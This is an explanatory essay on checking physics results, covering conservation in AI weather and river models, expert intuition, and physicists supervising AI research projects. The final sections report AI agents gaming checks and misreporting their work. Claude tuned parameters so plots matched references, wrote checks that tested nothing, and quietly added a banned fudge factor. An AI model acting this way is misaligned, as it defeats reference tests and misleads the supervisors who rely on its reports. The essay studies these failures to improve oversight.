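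| Model | Hydrostatic, meters of thickness | Geostrophic, meters per second | Blurring at 12 hours, km | Blurring at 10 days, km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | −0.2 | +0.2 | 112 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | −1.3 | +1.8 | 269 | 505 |
| GraphCast | −2.0 | +2.1 | 320 | 1,127 |
| NeuralGCM | −1.2 | −0.5 | 315 | 315 |
| FuXi | −3.4 | +28.8 | 334 | 3,128 |

All the learned models in the table are closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5, and FuXi is the closest. But FuXi's winds hardly fit its pressure field at all, so a smaller imbalance does not always mean a better model.

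Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute the low hydrostatic imbalance to smoothing. Developers usually train these models to minimize squared error, which penalizes a misplaced storm twice, once where the storm is missing and once where the forecast wrongly puts it. A blurred average of the possible storms has a lower error. Blurring also removes small irregularities, including those that interpolation and the adjustments to observations leave in ERA5. A forecast can look more balanced than the reference because it has lost detail.

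These models date from 2022 to 2024. Two other studies cover some newer models, but they test balance rather than drift. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and a smaller model called ArchesWeather with ERA5. All three were closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5 at most heights, and ArchesWeather, which has the coarsest grid, was much closer. When the group smoothed ERA5 until it had as little fine detail as each model, most of the differences disappeared. The forecasts covered only one step of 6 or 24 hours, so they don't show whether the balance lasts for ten days.

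A model with a finer grid had the opposite problem. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of Poly, a storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. The forecasts came from Bris, a Norwegian model with a grid spacing of 2.5 kilometers over northern Europe. Its wind speeds had a lower average error than those of MEPS, a physics-based model with the same spacing. But its winds were much further from geostrophic balance than those of MEPS or the reference, and the imbalance grew with time. Averaging each value over a square of 13 by 13 grid points, about 32 kilometers wide, removed most of the excess imbalance.

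The cause was fine-scale noise. The geostrophic wind depends on how steeply a surface of constant pressure slopes, and on a fine grid a tiny error in height causes a large error in slope. At the latitude of the storm, a false difference of 1 meter between points 2.5 kilometers apart changes the calculated wind by about 33 meters per second. With points 28 kilometers apart, roughly GraphCast's spacing, the same error changes it by only about 3 meters per second. The outcome of the check depends on the grid as well as the model.

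Pasquini and colleagues also checked the mass budget of small volumes of air. Where air spreads out horizontally, more air must flow in from above or below. This link between horizontal and vertical flow was clear in MEPS and the reference but absent from Bris at small scales.

Near the center of the storm, the winds in Bris were too close to balance. The air there moves in a tight curve, so the balance includes the centrifugal force. After the group removed noise by fitting a smooth surface to each pressure field, the winds in Bris were within about 5 meters per second of balance, while those in MEPS and the reference departed from it by up to 15. Some departure is realistic, partly because a storm moves as it rotates. Bris also underestimated the strongest winds by at least 10 meters per second in a 30-hour forecast.

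### Making a weather model conserve mass and energy

Developers can also make a model obey the budgets. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained two versions of FuXi on a coarser grid than the original's. One was an ordinary network. The other had a built-in constraint, meaning that the structure of the model forces every output to obey the law. After each six-hour step, it replaces negative amounts of water with zero and then makes three corrections:

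1. It adjusts the humidity so that the mass of dry air stays constant.
2. It multiplies precipitation everywhere by the same factor so that the water budget closes.
3. It multiplies temperature everywhere by the same factor so that the energy budget closes.

If evaporation adds 100 units of water to the atmosphere during a step and the amount of vapor rises by 2 units, precipitation must be 98 units. If the network predicts 103, the correction multiplies precipitation everywhere by 98/103, or about 0.95.

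The corrections reduced the gap in the energy budget from around 10¹⁶ watts, or 20 watts per square meter, to around 10⁹ watts. The smaller gap shows that the software works, but not that the forecasts are better, because the corrections close the budget whatever the network predicts. The group therefore compared the forecasts with the weather recorded in ERA5.

Precipitation forecasts improved most. On a score based on sorting days into dry, light and heavy precipitation, the ordinary version was about 20% worse than HRES for the first two days. The constrained version was slightly worse than HRES until day three and then 5–7% better. From about day four, it also had smaller errors than the ordinary version in pressure, temperature and wind. The constraint did not reduce blurring, and it improved the predicted flows of heat and radiation by only 0.3–0.5%.

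Sha and colleagues attribute the better precipitation forecasts to less false drizzle. The ordinary version predicted light precipitation in places that are usually dry, such as the South Pole and parts of West Africa. It also predicted about 0.5 × 10⁹ kilograms per second, or 3%, more global precipitation than the constrained version. (The paper omits "per second", but about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ kilograms of rain and snow fall on Earth every second, which matches the scale of its graph.) In the constrained version, false drizzle in a desert lowers the predicted precipitation everywhere else, including where the prediction was right. That raises the training error, so the network learns not to predict drizzle in dry places.

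### River budgets with unmeasured flows

Hydrologists have streamflow records and rainfall estimates for a river basin, but they usually lack good data on evaporation and groundwater. In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that these data limitations might help explain why neural networks predict rivers better than traditional models do. A traditional model has to conserve mass, so an error in the rainfall data becomes an error in the predicted flow, while an ordinary network can correct for it.

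*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 530 river basins in the United States. It compared an ordinary neural network, a neural network that conserves mass, and a conceptual model, which represents a basin as a few connected stores of water. The study used two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, which differ in their long-term totals. In the eastern half of the country, Daymet tends to show more rain, probably too much.

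The mass-conserving network also tracks water in a set of stores. Each day it divides the rain among them in fractions that add up to 1, moves water between them, and releases part of it. The network learns the fractions from data, but it can't create or destroy water. One store collects unmeasured losses, such as evaporation, and its outflow doesn't count toward the river's flow. The network can therefore get rid of surplus rain, but it can't add rain that the data missed.

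The group measured skill on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow. The table gives the median over all basins.

| Rainfall data | Ordinary network | Mass-conserving network | Conceptual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With Daymet, enforcing conservation lowered the network's median score by 0.01, while the conceptual model's median was 0.12 below the ordinary network's. With NLDAS, enforcing conservation did not change the median. On a related score, the ordinary network did better in about 61% of the basins with Daymet, but the constrained network did better in 53% with NLDAS. Frame and colleagues conclude that Beven was right about the direction of the effect, but it explains only a small part of the networks' advantage. They attribute the rest to how conceptual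 models describe a basin.

They also measured mutual information, which is how much information the predicted flows contain about the observed ones. With Daymet, it was 0.40 for the ordinary network, 0.37 for the constrained one and 0.33 for the conceptual model. By this measure, enforcement accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between the ordinary network and the conceptual model, compared with less than a tenth by the skill score.

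Enforcing mass conservation reduced accuracy more in years with rare floods. In *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues trained the networks only on years without a flood larger than one expected every five years, then tested them on years with larger floods. The median skill was 0.81 without the constraint and 0.77 with it. The constrained network typically underestimated the highest flows by 24%, compared with 17% for the ordinary one. The group had expected the constraint to help because an ordinary network can lose some of the water from an exceptionally heavy rain.

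A preprint, *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, reports that enforcing the water balance helps when data are scarce. The researchers trained a separate network for each basin, with between 1 and 15 years of data. With three years of data, the constraint made the network less sensitive to its random starting values in 450 basins (85%). In 67% of basins, it also helped networks trained on the driest years predict the wettest ones. A referee objected that good river models need training on many basins at once, so the constraint may have helped only networks that were already weak.

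The two results are compatible. As Frame and colleagues point out in the flood study, a constraint can only reduce the range of relationships that a network can represent. The constraint helps if it steers training toward a better relationship. A network trained on three years of data from a single river may well need that help, but one trained on many years of data from hundreds of rivers can learn a good approximation to the water balance without it, and can also learn where the rainfall data are wrong.

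The type of data error may also explain why enforcing the budgets helped the weather forecasts more. ERA5's budgets don't close exactly, but its average trends in water and energy are close to zero, and it includes the main flows at the surface and the top of the atmosphere. Daymet's errors in the eastern United States are persistent and mostly in one direction, and a basin's other flows are largely unmeasured.

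Every river basin conserves mass, but checking whether the measured budget closes would have been a poor way to choose between these datasets or models. Both networks predicted better with Daymet than with NLDAS, although Daymet's totals appear to be less accurate. Daymet's rainfall data contain more information about the rivers, which a network can use once it has learned to allow for the bias. The conceptual model could not allow for the bias, and with Daymet it predicted far too much water in many eastern rivers.

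Strict conservation is still necessary in long simulations of the whole Earth. A model that lost a little water from every basin each year could eventually drain the simulated planet.

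## How experts come to sense that a result is wrong

Simple subtraction will show a gap in a river basin's water budget, but deciding what caused the gap takes someone who knows the basin. The other checks also depend partly on a rule and partly on the knowledge of the person applying it.

### What the rules leave open

Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, describe the unit check as mostly algorithmic, but checks of magnitudes, special cases and limits as open, because somebody has to choose the reference number, the case or the limit. One of their examples is an object falling through a fluid with a drag proportional to its speed:

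v(t) = gτ + (v0 − gτ)e^(−t/τ), where τ = m/k

Here v0 is the starting speed, m is the mass, and k is the strength of the drag. After a long time the exponential term approaches zero and the speed settles at mg/k. We can confirm this separately, because at a steady speed the drag, kv, must equal the weight, mg. We could also let g grow without limit, which gives an infinite final speed. That is plausible too, but many wrong formulas would give the same answer, so the check is nearly worthless. The algebra doesn't show which limit to prefer.

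Checking special cases also works only where the answer is known in advance. A formula for the acceleration of a block sliding down a slope is easy to check at 90 degrees, where the block is in free fall, but at 27 degrees there is no familiar value to compare it with.

An order-of-magnitude check requires choosing which effects to ignore. For example, if we spread the sun's power over a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit, each square meter receives about 1,400 watts, but a square meter of ground facing the midday sun receives about 1,000. The calculation is correct above the atmosphere, which removes roughly a quarter of the light. A reader who didn't know this could mistake the difference for an error.

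Rules help even less in deciding whether an odd result is an error or a discovery. In beta decay, physicists knew for years how much energy was missing before they agreed on the reason.

Hofmann and colleagues also surveyed 31 physicists at the University of Göttingen, from doctoral candidates to professors. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average agreement that the checks are indispensable was 0.86. Their agreement that students have difficulty with a check was 0.51 for limits and 0.30 for units. The sample is small and comes from one faculty, but the ratings fit the idea that choosing what to test is the hard part.

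### What experts see in a problem

To choose a good check, a person has to recognize which physical principle governs the problem. The classic evidence that experts do this comes from *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). Eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook mechanics problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them.

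Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and their piles barely changed when they sorted the cards again. But the two groups put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven of them paired two problems about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved using conservation of energy. Of the 20 categories that more than one person in a group used, the two groups shared only five.

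The experts were slower at first, taking about 45 seconds per problem compared with the novices' 30, so they were not simply seeing the same things more quickly.

In a second experiment, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems that paired the same objects with different principles. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. One novice sorted entirely by objects and wording, and labeled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although they required conservation of momentum. A professor's sort matched the intended principles in all but one case.

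Someone who sees a problem as about energy has an obvious check, the total energy, but seeing it as about "blocks on slopes" doesn't suggest one. The experiments used small groups and measured how people sorted problems, not how well they found errors. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the task with whole classes and found a much wider range of skill among beginners than the original study suggests.

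Experts can be misled by appearances too. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether pairs of problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on the underlying principles, but superficial similarity clearly made their judgments worse.

### Teaching the checks

Students rarely check their answers unless someone tells them to. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Physikspezifische Betrachtungsweisen zur Förderung des Formelverständnisses*, cite a 2013 study in which only 8% did so on their own. Many don't know what checking a formula involves. Thompson and Akinyemi, in *Introductory student interpretation of validity checks of expressions*, asked beginners how to check an expression and collected 214 written responses. Most proposed deriving the expression again or comparing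 it with another source, such as a classmate or an authority.

Prompting students to reflect on a result mainly helps them with easy checks, such as units. *ACER* (2012) describes interviews in which researchers asked eight more advanced students to reflect on expressions they had just derived. Several found small mistakes, usually by checking units, but only one connected a term in an expression to familiar physics.

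That connection can expose an error. In *Mathematical Sensemaking as Seeking Coherence between Calculations and Concepts* (2019), students had to judge a wrong formula for how fast a rod turns after a bullet hits it, without doing the full calculation. Only two approaches exposed the error. Some students considered how a heavier bullet or rod should affect the speed, and saw that the formula predicted a different effect. Others compared the speeds before and after the collision and noticed that the formula made the speed increase, which is impossible.

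Several teachers have built such checks into their courses. In 2010 Aaron Warren reported on a mechanics course in which students had to test a faulty derivation by a fictional classmate. In one exercise, they had to give the acceleration of an object on a slope at an angle where they already knew the answer. The students became much better at using unit checks and special cases, and also better at solving problems.

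Later studies of what students learn have had more mixed results. In a mechanics course described by Hofmann and colleagues, early homework assignments specified which check to use, and later ones only required students to make sense of the result. When students could choose, they mostly checked units and special cases and seldom checked limits. In a course on electricity and magnetism, many students took the limit correctly but never compared the outcome with the physical situation. When they chose their own limits, they preferred limits in familiar quantities such as distance and speed.

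Most earlier studies had lacked controls, so Hofmann's group ran a seven-week trial in which two sets of students tested the same formulas. One set practiced checking units and how one quantity changes with another, and the other practiced checking special cases and limits. In a 2026 review, the group reported that students in several studies, including one of its own, used checks more often after explicit teaching, though the gain varied by check.

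This is good evidence that teaching works within a course, but much weaker evidence that students keep the habit when homework doesn't require it, or that they catch more errors in unfamiliar subjects. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) suggests that students already have many of the necessary ideas and that a small prompt can sometimes bring them out, but that much of the rest takes years among physicists to learn.

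Practice at spotting wrong answers matters because people may not check an answer that feels right. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, which takes only a few seconds to check. Yet about half the students at top American universities, and up to 90% at less selective ones, give the wrong answer.

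### When a sense of wrongness is reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuitive judgment, and the psychologist Gary Klein its successes. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory and the memory supplies the answer. By one estimate, chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns.

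Recognition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Experienced nurses can often tell that a newborn has a dangerous infection before a blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock traders have no comparable signs to learn, because the current price already reflects any public information that would predict future prices.

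Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early 20th-century physician was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his suspicions and didn't wash his hands, so he was infecting them himself.

People's confidence in their intuition is a poor guide to whether it is reliable. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking instead at the environment and at the person's history of learning in it. A 1992 review they cite found real expertise among physicists, mathematicians and astronomers, and poor performance among stockbrokers and intelligence analysts.

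A physicist who has derived thousands of results meets both conditions in much of their work. The laws stay the same, and mistakes often show up within hours, when a limit comes out wrong or a simulation diverges. After enough of these failures, a formula can look wrong before the physicist has worked out why. For example, most physicists will object at once to a formula for the period of a simple pendulum that contains the mass of the weight. They can explain afterward that bodies of any mass fall with the same acceleration.

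However, expertise is usually uneven. Auditors may judge unpaid bills well but signs of fraud badly, and a physicist's sense of what looks right may not extend to a neighboring field. In frontier research, feedback can also take decades. For example, physicists had come to trust mirror symmetry without any feedback on whether it held for the weak force. Klein counts the ability to recognize that a situation is new as a sign of real expertise.

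### Errors from a fluent machine

Experts take some cues from the physics and others from the writer. People who handle notation confidently and explain each step clearly usually understand what they are doing, so readers can reasonably trust a polished derivation more than a clumsy one. This cue is unreliable for language models, which write well whether or not the result is right.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 derivations are wrong, and that people polish 80% of the correct ones but only 20% of the wrong ones. A reader who accepts only polished work accepts 480 correct derivations and 80 wrong ones, so 14% of the accepted ones are wrong. If a machine polishes all 1,000, the same reader can no longer use polish to tell correct derivations from wrong ones, and accepts them all, including the 40% that are wrong.

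The errors may also be where experts don't expect them. Terence Tao said in a 2025 interview with Lex Fridman that AI-written proofs often look flawless but can contain mistakes no human would make. Experienced readers tend to skim routine steps and slow down at difficult ones, where people usually go wrong. This saves time with human authors, but readers who do it can miss a machine's error in a routine step.

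An example from an engineering course shows how odd the errors can be. In *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions*, Rape (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to write a solution containing several deliberate mistakes and to list them. In the problem, a rigid beam turns about a pin and two identical round rods help support it. In the model's solution, one rod is four times as far from the pin as the other.

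The model listed three mistakes, and its account of each one is wrong:

- It said that it had used the wrong signs in an equation for the turning forces. But its "correct" equation is the same one multiplied by −1.
- It used d² for the area of a round rod instead of πd²/4, and said that this made the stresses about 1.27 times too large. A larger area makes them too small.
- It said that it should have required both rods to stretch equally. But the far end of a rigid beam moves farther as the beam turns, so the more distant rod stretches four times as much.

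The solution also contains an error that is not on the list: it sets the forces in the two rods equal to the whole load and leaves out the force from the pin. The list could easily reassure a reader, because a student who could write such a tidy list of mistakes would probably have understood the problem. A special case reveals the missing force without the algebra. If the load sits directly over the pin, the pin carries all of it and the rods carry nothing, but the model's equation still puts the full load on the rods.

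Checks like this one remain useful because they test the result, whoever or whatever produced it. A physicist's knowledge of how pins, pendulums and collisions behave is as useful for judging a machine's work as for judging a student's. Knowledge of how authors tend to go wrong is less useful, and the physicist may have to learn it again for each new model.

Rape also measured how well 24 students could criticize AI solutions to problems in the strength of materials. On two midterm exams, half the class criticized the AI's solution to each problem while the other half solved the problem themselves. The critics averaged 21.2 points out of 25 and the solvers 19.1. The critics scored higher in seven of the eight topics. In the eighth, they averaged 18 and the solvers 21.3. Rape judged the AI's solution in that topic to be fundamentally flawed, although the prompt had asked for a mostly correct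 one.

That may mean the students could find slips in a sound argument but were slower to reject one that was wrong from the start. Each group had only about a dozen students, so chance could also explain the result. The two kinds of question also had different grading rules, so the higher scores don't show that criticizing is easier than solving.

### Unwritten or unwritable

If experts recognize errors from cues, we could try to write the cues down for a machine, though the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi doubted that written rules could capture everything an expert knows. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider stays upright by steering into each fall, along a curve that depends on the bicycle's lean angle and speed. Riders follow this rule without knowing it, and learning the rule doesn't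 enable anyone to ride.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied physics laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. No group succeeded from the published descriptions alone. Each one needed contact with people who had already built a working laser.

One reason, Collins later explained, was that a certain wire had to be short. The first builders didn't know this, and others got it right only by copying the layout. But once somebody had identified the problem, a single sentence could describe it. This supports the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray, who replied in 2000 that much supposedly tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, often because writing it down would cost more than it was worth.

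The nurses' experience supports the same reply. At first they could not say how they recognized infections. Researchers asked them about specific cases in detail and identified a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to create a training program, which spread widely.

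A formula can sometimes reproduce an expert's judgment without the expert having to explain it. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments that weighted the test's 11 scales. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on, because they treated similar cases consistently. But people had chosen the question and the list of inputs, and both were fixed.

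Part of choosing a physics check can be automated in a similar way. The formula for the falling object has five inputs, so a program can try all ten limits in which one of them goes to zero or infinity. Nobody has to pick out the interesting limits, but the program still needs the right answer for at least some of them, and for a new theory nobody may have written that down. Like the students, the language models that Lu and colleagues tested had trouble finding a useful case.

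Collins accepts that some tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguishes it from bodily skills such as balance and from knowledge that people can acquire only by taking part in a community. Knowing how seriously physicists would take a reported violation of energy conservation is arguably of the last kind, because it depends on conversations, reputations and earlier false alarms. The judgments studied in nurses and clinicians recur often enough for researchers to compare them with outcomes. Discoveries don't recur, so this evidence gives much less reason to expect a written rule for telling a discovery from an error.

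### Losing the skill

People who learned to recognize errors through practice may lose some of that ability if a machine takes over the practice. The best-known evidence comes from a colonoscopy study that Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. They studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to point out polyps. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterward.

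The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and other things changed too. It included 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, about half of the latter with AI, so a heavier workload may have contributed. Three months is also a short time to lose a visual skill like finding polyps on a screen.

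There is little direct evidence about scientists, but the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe give reason for concern, especially about students, who have no earlier skill to rely on. Someone who receives finished derivations from an AI sees many results but few of their own attempts fail. A fairly simple direct test would be to give researchers derivations with planted errors before and after a year of routine AI use, and compare how many errors they find with how many are found by colleagues who did the work by hand.

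## What supervising physicists caught in AI-run projects

Two physicists who supervised AI models through whole research projects kept detailed records of what went wrong. *Vibe Physics* (2026), by Matthew Schwartz of Harvard University, describes a particle-physics calculation that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 carried out in December 2025. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes 57 sessions in which Claude models wrote a program to predict how galaxies cluster. In both projects, the AI's output sometimes agreed with trusted results even though the work behind it was wrong.

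### A collider calculation by text prompts alone

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can produce a spray of other particles. The C-parameter describes the spray's shape with a number from 0 to 1. It is 0 if all the particles move along one line and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. Three particles can reach at most 3/4, when they have equal energies and fly apart at 120 degrees to one another, so higher values require at least four particles.

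This causes trouble at C = 3/4, a point called the Sudakov shoulder. The first approximation allows only three particles, so the predicted distribution drops abruptly to zero there. The next one allows a fourth, but it contains terms such as ln²(C − 3/4), which grow without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. Resummation fixes this by adding up the largest terms from every order of approximation, which gives a smooth curve. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber had already done this for the very largest terms, and Schwartz wanted the next level of accuracy.

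He chose the problem because he was confident that he could solve it himself. When he asked the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, they all failed, so he supervised Claude step by step. He allowed himself only text prompts and could not edit files or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in work by GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.0 if he had used only text prompts to get it. The three models drew up a plan with 102 tasks.

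After three days, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The draft's plots agreed with EVENT2, an established program that simulates such collisions. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. When asked about a suspicious term containing ln 3, Claude answered that it had been "masking the problem".

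A later plot had a convincing but incomplete uncertainty band. Physicists estimate the uncertainty of such a prediction by varying the energy scales in the calculation, because the exact answer would not depend on them. Schwartz had asked for three scales to be varied, those of the initial collision, the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy ("soft") radiation. Claude decided that the collision-scale variation was too large and left it out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The final paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), varies the collision scale by a factor of two in each direction, and its uncertainty band extends about 15–20% either way near the shoulder.

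The most serious error was in the paper's opening formula, which splits the prediction into separate factors for the collision, the jets and the soft radiation. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The result looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the error right away. He then needed hours to confirm that the jet factor was the problem. Once he told Claude to derive that factor from first principles, it corrected the formula and recalculated what depended on it.

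The draft also included, without a derivation, the claim that soft radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. When Schwartz asked the model to start over, it found that the increase depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane of the three main particles. Checking the case where all the particles lie in one plane would have exposed the error quickly, because C cannot exceed 3/4 in that case, so a soft particle emitted within the plane cannot push it above the shoulder.

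### Cross-checks that took five minutes

Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks would test its results, although they are standard in the field. A brief instruction was then enough for Claude to do each check in about five minutes. He estimates that a student new to them might need two weeks for each. Every check exposed bugs in the equations or the code.

One of them was renormalization-group invariance. The factors for the collision, the jets and the soft radiation each depend on an arbitrary energy scale, but the prediction cannot, so the three dependences must cancel. If γ_H, γ_J and γ_S measure how strongly each factor depends on the scale, the condition in Schwartz's paper is

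γ_H = γ_J + γ_S

With five types of quark, the paper's formulas give γ_J = −40.57 and γ_S = 12.45. Their sum is −28.12, which equals γ_H. But an error that raised γ_J and lowered γ_S by the same amount would pass this check.

Checking the fixed-order limit reveals that error. If we expand the resummed formula in powers of the strength of the strong force, the first terms must match the ordinary approximation, including a coefficient that Catani and Webber had published. That coefficient depends on γ_J + 2γ_S, which must equal −15.67. An error that cancels in γ_J + γ_S still changes γ_J + 2γ_S. Together, the two conditions determine both numbers, provided that γ_H and the published coefficient are right.

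The paper includes another version of this check, in which lowering a parameter t from 1 toward 0 gradually switches off the resummation. As t approaches 0, the resummed curve should approach the corresponding part of the ordinary approximation, and it does.

Some of Claude's checks tested nothing. When asked to confirm that its formulas had the right fixed-order limit, Claude repeatedly wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. In code for a still more accurate version, it multiplied the known result by a factor that equals 1 in the limit, so the code passed the limit check regardless of the factor's value elsewhere.

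Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check detailed write-ups of Claude's calculations. The models caught some of one another's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude then used. Agreement among all three was a good sign but not a guarantee, because Schwartz found a few places where all of them had missed terms. For example, none could correctly apply MS-bar, a standard convention for removing infinities, or get rid of a stray log(4π). MS-bar should remove that constant along with the infinities, so a specialist who sees it left over knows that something went wrong.

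The project took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI.

### A program for galaxy clustering

Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, already had a reference program, CLASS-PT, for the calculation the AI agent was to program. The new version had to match its nine power spectra to within about 1%. A power spectrum describes how unevenly matter or galaxies are distributed at each length scale. The new program is useful because it can also calculate how its predictions change with each input.

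Nguyen set up the checks before the agent wrote any code. Each part of the program had to pass reference tests that compared its output with CLASS-PT's. Each new session could read in a shared log what earlier ones had tried. The rules also required tests at several sets of cosmological parameters and banned fudge factors, which are numbers that have no derivation and are adjusted until a test passes.

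The log lists 15 issues. The agent solved ten by itself, usually by comparing intermediate values with the reference until it found the faulty line. The ten included a matrix stored in the wrong order and several incomplete matrices.

Nguyen sped up two more fixes by noticing that results were the wrong size. In one case, the code contained an extra factor of h³. Cosmologists often measure distances in units that include h, the Hubble constant divided by 100 kilometers per second per megaparsec, which is about 0.67. A power spectrum has the dimension of volume, so converting it between these units and ordinary ones involves h³. The extra factor made the results about 3.3 times too small. Neither comparing the shapes of two curves nor checking dimensions would reveal a constant factor like this.

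### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong structure

After 24 sessions, the three simplest spectra matched the reference. The other six, which describe how clustering appears to depend on direction, had errors between 8% and 86%. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion toward or away from us also changes the redshift, which distorts the map along the line of sight.

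The problem was a kind of blurring. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred separation between galaxies, and large-scale motions have since blurred it. In a map based on redshifts, the blurring is stronger along the line of sight. Its strength is

Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1) σ_BAO²

Here μ is 0 across the line of sight and 1 along it, f describes how fast cosmic structure grows, and the two σ's measure the motions that cause the blurring. The strength is σ_v² at μ = 0 and (1 + f)²σ_v² at μ = 1, where the last term vanishes. The tests used a time in cosmic history when f was about 0.7, so the strength is nearly three times as great along the line of sight as across it.

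The agent's program assumed the same blurring in every direction, so no choice of coefficients could make all six spectra correct. For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients, added terms and compared matrix entries with the reference, and each change that improved one spectrum made another worse. The agent used its log to avoid repeating failed attempts, but it could not tell from the log that all such attempts would fail.

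Nguyen first warned the agent in a general prompt that the current structure might be wrong, and asked it to reconsider whether that structure could represent the physics at all. The agent reaffirmed its design and went back to the coefficients. Nguyen then told it that the blurring depends on direction. The agent recognized that a second part of CLASS-PT, which it had found in its first sessions, handled this dependence. In a single session, it rewrote the program to calculate the spectrum at a series of angles and combine the results numerically. The errors fell to 1–2%, and four of the six spectra passed immediately.

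The reference tests had worked throughout, rejecting the program for 33 sessions. The agent lacked a hypothesis about why the program was failing, and the general prompt didn't supply one. But the episode does not prove that the agent needed a physical idea. Pointing it to the other part of CLASS-PT might have been enough, but Nguyen did not test that.

### The number 0.27

Two spectra still had errors of 1–2%. The agent added a factor, α, to scale a correction in the formula for the blurred signal, and tried values between 0 and 1. At α = 0.27, all nine spectra were within 1% of the reference. The program now passed every reference test, and the agent saved this version as finished.

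The written instructions had prohibited fudge factors from the start. The agent did not report a violation, because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing physical formula. This reading was not absurd, since the theory does contain free parameters, but each of those stands for a specific physical effect.

Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent correctly answered that α appeared in neither. Setting α to zero then raised the errors in the simplest spectra above 1%, although those spectra had passed before the agent introduced α. Nguyen concluded that α was compensating for a fault in the program's structure.

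The test at zero would not have been enough on its own, because it shows that a result depends on a number, and only the theory can show whether the number should be there. Setting gravity to zero in Stokes's formula for a falling sphere also gives the wrong answer, even though gravity belongs in the formula.

The fault was that one part of the program still used the same blurring in every direction. The correction took three lines of code and replaced a fudge factor that had been in use for 50 minutes. All nine spectra then passed without any adjusted number.

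Nguyen had required tests at other cosmological parameters from the beginning. Those tests should have exposed a number tuned to one set of parameters, but this one was found another way. Nguyen now recommends having software set every tuned number to an extreme value and repeat the tests before it accepts new code, so that the check doesn't depend on an alert supervisor.

### The same model with and without a physicist

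Neither project shows what the AI would have achieved alone. *COLLIDER-BENCH* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. It gave AI agents ten tasks based on published searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. Each task required the agent to simulate a hypothetical particle and predict how many collisions of various kinds the particle would add to the data.

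An expert first worked through all ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. The error measure is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a prediction of no events. The worst error in these supervised runs was 0.33, which became the pass mark for agents working alone. Without the expert, Opus 4.7 had an average error below 0.33 on two tasks, and GPT-5.5 on three.

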